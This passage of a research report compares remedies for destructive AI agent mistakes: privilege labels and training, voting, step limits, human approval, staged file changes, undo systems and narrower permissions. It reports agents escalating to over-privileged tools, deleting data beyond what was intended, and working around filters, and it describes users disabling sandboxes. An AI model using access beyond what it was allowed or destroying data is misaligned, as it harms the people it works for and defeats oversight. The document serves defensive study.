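Separate accounts work for agents as they do for human operators, because the operating system enforces an account's limits regardless of who or what is using it. They also help investigators, who can't easily tell an agent's commands from an engineer's if both use the same login. Limits built into tools also work for agents, as long as the agent has no other way to take the same action.

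Tested backups limit the damage from mistakes by both human operators and agents. After its outage, GitLab planned to monitor its backups, test automatically that it could restore them and make one person responsible for protecting the data. It focused on recovery instead of blocking particular commands because a safer delete command would prevent only one of many ways to lose data. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to agents, which can write a new command when a filter blocks the usual one. However, backups protect against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete them too.

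Nagaraja and colleagues propose testing an operator's changes before they affect users. In their system, the operator works on a server that is isolated from the live service but receives copies of real requests, and software checks the server's responses before it goes live. This would have caught 28 of the 42 mistakes in their experiments. It should also work for agents, because it checks how the server behaves, whatever the reason for the change. It would help mostly by catching wrong settings, and it would miss some harmful acts. The 14 mistakes it would have missed in the experiments included unnecessary restarts.

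Requiring a second person's approval can work for agents too, but under narrower conditions. The approver has to see the exact command and its target before the command runs, and needs enough time and knowledge to judge it. A colleague who knows that the setup note is out of date could stop the log-file deletion. Another copy of the agent that reads the same note probably would not, so it should not count as the second person. No one can carefully review hundreds of commands an hour, so a company may have to require approval only for actions that would be hard to undo.

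Other safeguards depend more on the operator. GitLab decided to make its command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer was using. This helps an agent only if the label appears in the text the model reads and the model takes it into account. Disciplinary action works only on someone with something to lose, and an operator must remember a mistake to learn from it. An instruction to ask when in doubt depends on the operator having doubts at the right moment. It was no help with the S3 slip and would not help with an agent that is 95% sure of the wrong folder.

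This division resembles the one Reason (2000) drew in *Human error* between two ways of managing mistakes. One concentrates on the person who made the error and on failings such as forgetfulness and inattention. The other, as AHRQ PSNet's *Human error* (2015) summarises it, concentrates on the conditions in which people work. Reason favoured changing the conditions because human nature is so hard to change. A model's developer, however, can retrain the model. The company that runs the agent on its servers usually can't, but it can change the accounts, tools and backups.

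## Trials of remedies

A remedy can reduce any of the three factors in the expected loss: the chance of an error, the chance that the error takes effect, or the loss the agent could cause. Training, instructions and voting can make errors rarer. Step limits and human approval can stop an error before it does damage. Narrower permissions reduce the loss the agent could cause, and an undo system can reverse some of the damage afterwards. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies separately, on different models and tasks, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

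### Training agents to use weaker tools

Training models to refuse harmful requests, which developers already do, might also make agents more careful with powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested this on two small models with AgentAlign, a published method for teaching agents to refuse harmful tasks. The method worked as intended in a separate test of harmful requests, where Ministral-8B's refusal rate rose from zero to 80% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 22% to 86%.

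The training slightly reduced the needless use of stronger tools in one model and increased it in the other. In ToolPrivBench, the set of simulated tasks in which weaker tools fail temporarily, the rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for Ministral and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for Qwen. This is understandable, because the training taught the models to recognise harmful requests and did not cover which tool to use. A request to enrol a student in a course is harmless, so a model trained this way has no reason to refuse it.

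The researchers then trained three small Qwen3 models to consider privilege when choosing tools. The models first imitated a larger model's examples of how to compare tools' permissions and tell a temporary fault from a real limitation. They then practised on simulated tasks. The reward was highest for finishing with an ordinary tool, lower for escalating after a serious attempt with ordinary tools, and lowest for choosing a powerful tool immediately.

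After this training, the rate of needless use of stronger tools fell from 65% to 27% in Qwen3-8B. It was 40% in Qwen3-4B and 19% in a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering. The models kept at least 96% of their earlier scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool choice.

Some of the improvement may be escalation that was only delayed, because the reward allowed escalation after the agent had tried the ordinary tools, and the benchmark's measure doesn't count such late escalations. No scenario appeared in both training and test, but the tasks followed the same design, so it is unclear how well the training would carry over to real tools. Even after training, Qwen3-8B escalated far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without this training.

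### Privilege labels and instructions

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change the text it reads. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* added a label to every tool description in ToolPrivBench that gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the ordinary tool for changing an employee's manager was labeled "write, cost 3/10", while a tool that wrote directly to the staff database was labeled "administer, cost 8/10". Eight models attempted all 544 scenarios with the labels, with an instruction to follow least privilege, with both, and with neither.

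Privilege labels reduced the share of scenarios in which an agent used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one. The largest drop was in Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. As a control, the researchers replaced the privilege labels with each tool's typical response time. This did not reduce early escalation in any model, and it raised the rate in DeepSeek-v3.2 from 19% to 31%. The content of the label therefore matters, and an apparently harmless addition to a tool's description can increase early escalation.

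With labels alone, however, most models still escalated, but they did so later. Qwen3.5-397B's early escalations fell by 19 points, but its escalations after trying every weaker tool rose by 15. The instruction helped more because it told agents to retry a failed tool or try another at the same level before moving up. The table shows how often each model finished the task without ever using a stronger tool.

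| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% | 14% | 24% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 41% | 63% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4% | 6% | 19% | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 14% | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19% | 22% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 52% | 69% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 15% | 30% | 20% |

Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, from 18.8% to 51.1% with both the instruction and the labels. GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with the instruction alone. Claude's figures are low because it tends to stop and report the fault, which counts as an unfinished task. Llama got worse because the labels made it call nonexistent tools in 296 scenarios, up from 96.

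Labels take little work to produce. A language model drafted all 3,264 in one pass, and an independent person agreed with the class for 82% of a sample. They also don't have to be exact. In a smaller test on two Qwen3 models, the labels kept most of their effect when 30% of their costs were random. But with both the labels and the instruction, Kimi K2.5 used a stronger tool in 57% of scenarios, so an operator can't rely on them to keep an agent away from a dangerous tool.

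The advice to retry also suits ToolPrivBench unusually well, because a second call to any weaker tool succeeds and does no harm. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 business workflows and 36 faults, covers a harder situation, in which a tool charges a customer's account but returns an error before confirming the payment. The agent can't tell whether the charge went through, so it tries again and charges the customer twice. To prevent this, the agent has to check the account before it retries, or the payment service has to recognise and ignore the repeated request.

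### Small steps and voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to make each step of a very long task more accurate. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that got 99.9% of them right would make about 1,000 mistakes.

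The system used a separate model call for each move. The call received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so no long record of earlier mistakes could build up in its input. It returned the next move and the resulting position. The software repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the position from that answer to the call for the next move.

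If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a step with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the lead required. For a model with 99.9% accuracy, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of finishing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. A model with 99% accuracy has a 34% chance with a lead of three and 99% with a lead of four. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which makes very long tasks affordable.

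The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, but it needed at least three model calls for each of more than a million moves.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model is right 40% of the time on a step and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its success rate on that step to 23%. Requiring a larger lead would reduce it further.

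The errors also have to be largely independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never made a mistake on the same move. In the full puzzle, however, a few moves produced wrong answers far more often than chance would predict, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced this problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long. About 10% of the overlong answers were wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 of the shorter ones.

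The steps must also be small. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time produces 1,000 correct moves in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts. Voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would therefore cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on each move separately, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

Server work rarely meets all these conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined what counted as one step, whereas an agent repairing a website has to work out both. Their software could compare two moves exactly, but on a server two differently worded commands may do the same thing. If every voter reads the web shop's outdated setup note, they will probably all vote to delete the wrong folder. Voting suits jobs made up of many small, well-defined decisions, if the software counts the votes before it runs anything.

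### Limiting the number of steps

Runs with meltdowns tend to be longer than other runs, so an operator could limit the number of steps an agent takes. Jha and colleagues used their recorded runs to estimate how many meltdowns each limit would have prevented and how many successful runs without a fault it would have cut short.

| Limit | Meltdowns prevented | Successful runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
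| 3 steps | 70% | 50% |
| 5 steps | 50% | 35% |
| 10 steps | 20% | 11% |
| 20 steps | 5% | 4% |

A ten-step limit is a poor trade-off for an operator whose agent seldom encounters a fault. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs encounter a fault, 65% of those end in a meltdown, and all the other jobs would succeed. The limit would prevent six or seven meltdowns but cut off about 100 jobs that would have succeeded.

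Limits based on the usual length of each task might work better, although Jha and colleagues point out that this length can be hard to know in advance. The harnesses in the study also divided work into steps differently, so the same limit was stricter in some than in others. Stopping an agent can leave a system without a configuration if the agent has deleted the old one and not yet written the new one.

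Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop seems more promising, because it greatly reduced unsafe requests in the blocked software repairs. Those tasks were impossible without outside help, so the experiment did not measure how often agents would hand over work they could have finished.

### Approval by people

Many harnesses require the user's approval before running a command. This can stop any kind of error, including one that no rule covers, but only if the user reads the request, understands what the command will do and knows enough to object.

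Permission requests take up the user's attention. Zhong and colleagues tested agents on 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or deleting. Claude Code asked for permission 0.9 times per task on average, Copilot 1.3 times and Gemini 2.2 times. A long session can produce hundreds of requests. Answering 200 of them at ten seconds each would take over half an hour and interrupt whatever else the user was doing.

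People respond to approval requests by switching them off, as experienced Claude Code users often do. Of the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 involved automatic approval. Another 31 involved requests that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

Approval requests can also lead users to approve more than they intend. In one example, Codex asked the user to approve a long line of shell code to replace a single word in a file outside the project. Choosing "don't ask again" would have approved every later edit made with the same command, in any file.

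Even an attentive user may not know the relevant fact, for example that the web shop's setup note is out of date. Zhong and colleagues' test doesn't measure how often people catch such errors, because its software always chose "allow".

One way to reduce the burden is to ask the user only about irreversible actions. Anthropic found that these made up 0.8% of its customers' tool calls, a rate that would mean about one request for every 125 calls. The harness would have to identify those actions correctly, which is difficult when a harmless-looking command can empty a database. Another way is to let the agent prepare changes and ask the user about the result before they take effect.

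### Staging and reversing file changes

Zhong and colleagues built a system of this second type, called YoloFS. It is a file system, the part of a computer that stores and retrieves files, and it sits between the agent and the real disk.

When the agent runs its command to delete everything beneath /data/shop, YoloFS marks the files as deleted in its own records and leaves the real files unchanged. The agent then sees an empty folder, while every program outside its session still sees the original files. If the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes only the copy. It also writes each change to a journal that it can replay later.

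After the command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent notices the current logs and unfinished reports in the list, it can go back to the previous snapshot and try a narrower command. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned attempt.

The agent can't commit its changes to the real disk. When it finishes, the engineer reviews the overall changes and either commits or discards them.

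The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command had a destructive side effect, such as a code-checking program that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, but they were still waiting for review, so a user could have rejected them.

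In one of those three, a script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment. The log-file agent might judge the deletion of the reports the same way, since the note would lead it to expect an empty /data/shop. The engineer would then have to spot her missing reports in a long list of deleted files.

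YoloFS did not hinder routine work. On the 112 ordinary tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and made 0.4 requests to the user per task instead of 0.9. Codex without YoloFS made equally few requests and completed every task. Reading and writing large files took about as long as usual. In a longer programming job, committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds.

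The larger drawbacks are the delay and the review. Deleting old logs would not free disk space until the engineer committed the change, and the agent's repairs would not reach a live website until then either. YoloFS also runs only on Linux. It covers only files, so it could not have reversed the PocketOS deletion, which the agent made through a hosting company's API.

### Undo for live services

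An agent repairing a failing service often can't wait for a review at the end. The idea of an undo system for such work predates language models. Brown and Patterson's *Undo for Operators* (2003), which *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) cites, applied it to an email store run by human operators.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar ability to a team of agents that repairs cloud services. Before each attempt, the system records the state of the service and calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. An agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is no higher afterwards, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise it reverses them, starting with the most recent, and the agent can try something else.

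In one of the paper's examples, an agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. The severity score rises from 15 to 30, so the system restores the earlier version and the score returns to 15.

STRATUS permits an action only if there is a matching way to undo it. It refuses some destructive commands and changes others. For example, if an agent issues a command to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead. Only one agent at a time may make changes, because an undo could otherwise erase another agent's work.

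In two sets of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as the best competing agents. This held with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, which are all now old models. Chen, Pan and colleagues attribute much of its success on difficult problems to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again. Being able to undo actions can therefore make an agent more capable as well as safer, because its first repair does not have to be right.

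The paper also proves that the severity score never ends up higher than it began, but the proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly. The researchers acknowledge that this is hard to achieve in a real cloud service. The proof does not cover what happens during an attempt, so customers could still lose access while the score is at 30. The score includes only problems that the monitoring detects. If an agent changed a backup setting without setting off an alert, the system would keep the change.

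There is little evidence from working services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, concludes that the evidence for rollback and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### What an undo system can't reverse

Undo restores an earlier state of a system the operator controls. A sent email has left that system. The operator can delete the copy in the "sent" folder, but the recipient still has the message and may already have acted on it.

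A leaked secret is even harder to deal with, because reading a file changes nothing that an undo system could restore. Once the agent has read a password, the harness sends it to the model as part of the text, often on another company's computers. The owner can replace the password so that it no longer works, but this does not reverse anything that somebody has already done with the old one.

In such cases the operator can only compensate for the harm, by sending a correction, refunding a payment or issuing a new password, so any prevention has to come before the action. YoloFS therefore lets users protect chosen files and folders. When the agent tries to open one, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user for permission. The request names the file, so the user can decide without interpreting a command. The answer can also become a rule for later attempts, whichever command the agent uses.

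### Narrower permissions

Removing a permission is the only one of these remedies that works without the agent's cooperation, a person's attention or a successful undo. The paper on the labelling experiment therefore recommends using privilege labels in addition to enforced limits, not in place of them.

Limits that are too narrow for ordinary work are hard to keep in place, and users can end up removing them entirely. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test programs and software builds. Harnesses then offered to run the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers encouraged users to turn it off. One Cursor user disabled the protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

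Permissions set separately for each task would avoid some of this, but they can also be set wrongly, and they don't protect whatever the agent is allowed to access.

### The remedies compared

Most of these remedies would have done little to prevent the log-file mistake. The agent did not need a stronger tool, so privilege training and labels would not have affected its choice. It ran the wrong command on its second tool call, before the step limits would have stopped it. Voting would probably have confirmed the wrong folder, and an approver who trusted the note might have accepted the command. Staging would have given the agent and the engineer a chance to notice the missing files. An account that could delete only inside the correct folder would have prevented the loss.

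If an agent uses an administrator tool in response to a temporary fault, removing the tool is the most reliable protection. Where the tool has to stay, labels with an instruction help. Combining remedies helps most when they fail for different reasons. Instructions and labels both fail if the model ignores them, but a restricted account still works.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
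| Training to refuse harmful requests | Needless use of strong tools fell by 6 points in one small model and rose by 10 in another | Retraining | Ordinary requests contain nothing to refuse |
| Privilege-aware training | Needless use fell to between 19% and 40% in three small models | Retraining, with slightly lower scores on most general tests | May only delay escalation |
| Privilege labels with an instruction | Safe completion rose in seven of eight models, by up to 32 points | Labels for every tool, and fewer finished tasks in some models | Several models still used strong tools in most scenarios |
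| Voting on small steps | More than a million puzzle moves without an error | At least three model calls per step | Errors that all the voters share, and work with no known plan |
| Step limit | A ten-step limit would have prevented 20% of meltdowns | 11% of successful runs cut short | Mistakes made in the first few steps |
| Human approval | Reports of misuse show how it fails, but not how often it succeeds | Frequent interruptions | Unread or unclear requests, and facts the approver lacks |
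| Staged file changes | An agent reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tests, and a user could reject the rest | A final review, and changes that take effect late | Databases, online services and leaked secrets |
| Undo and retry for cloud services | At least 1.5 times as many simulated repairs as competing agents | An undo for every action, and one agent making changes at a time | Harm during an attempt, undetected damage and outside effects |
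| Narrower permissions | The system enforces them whatever the agent does | Blocked work, which tempts users to remove the limits | Damage inside the limits |
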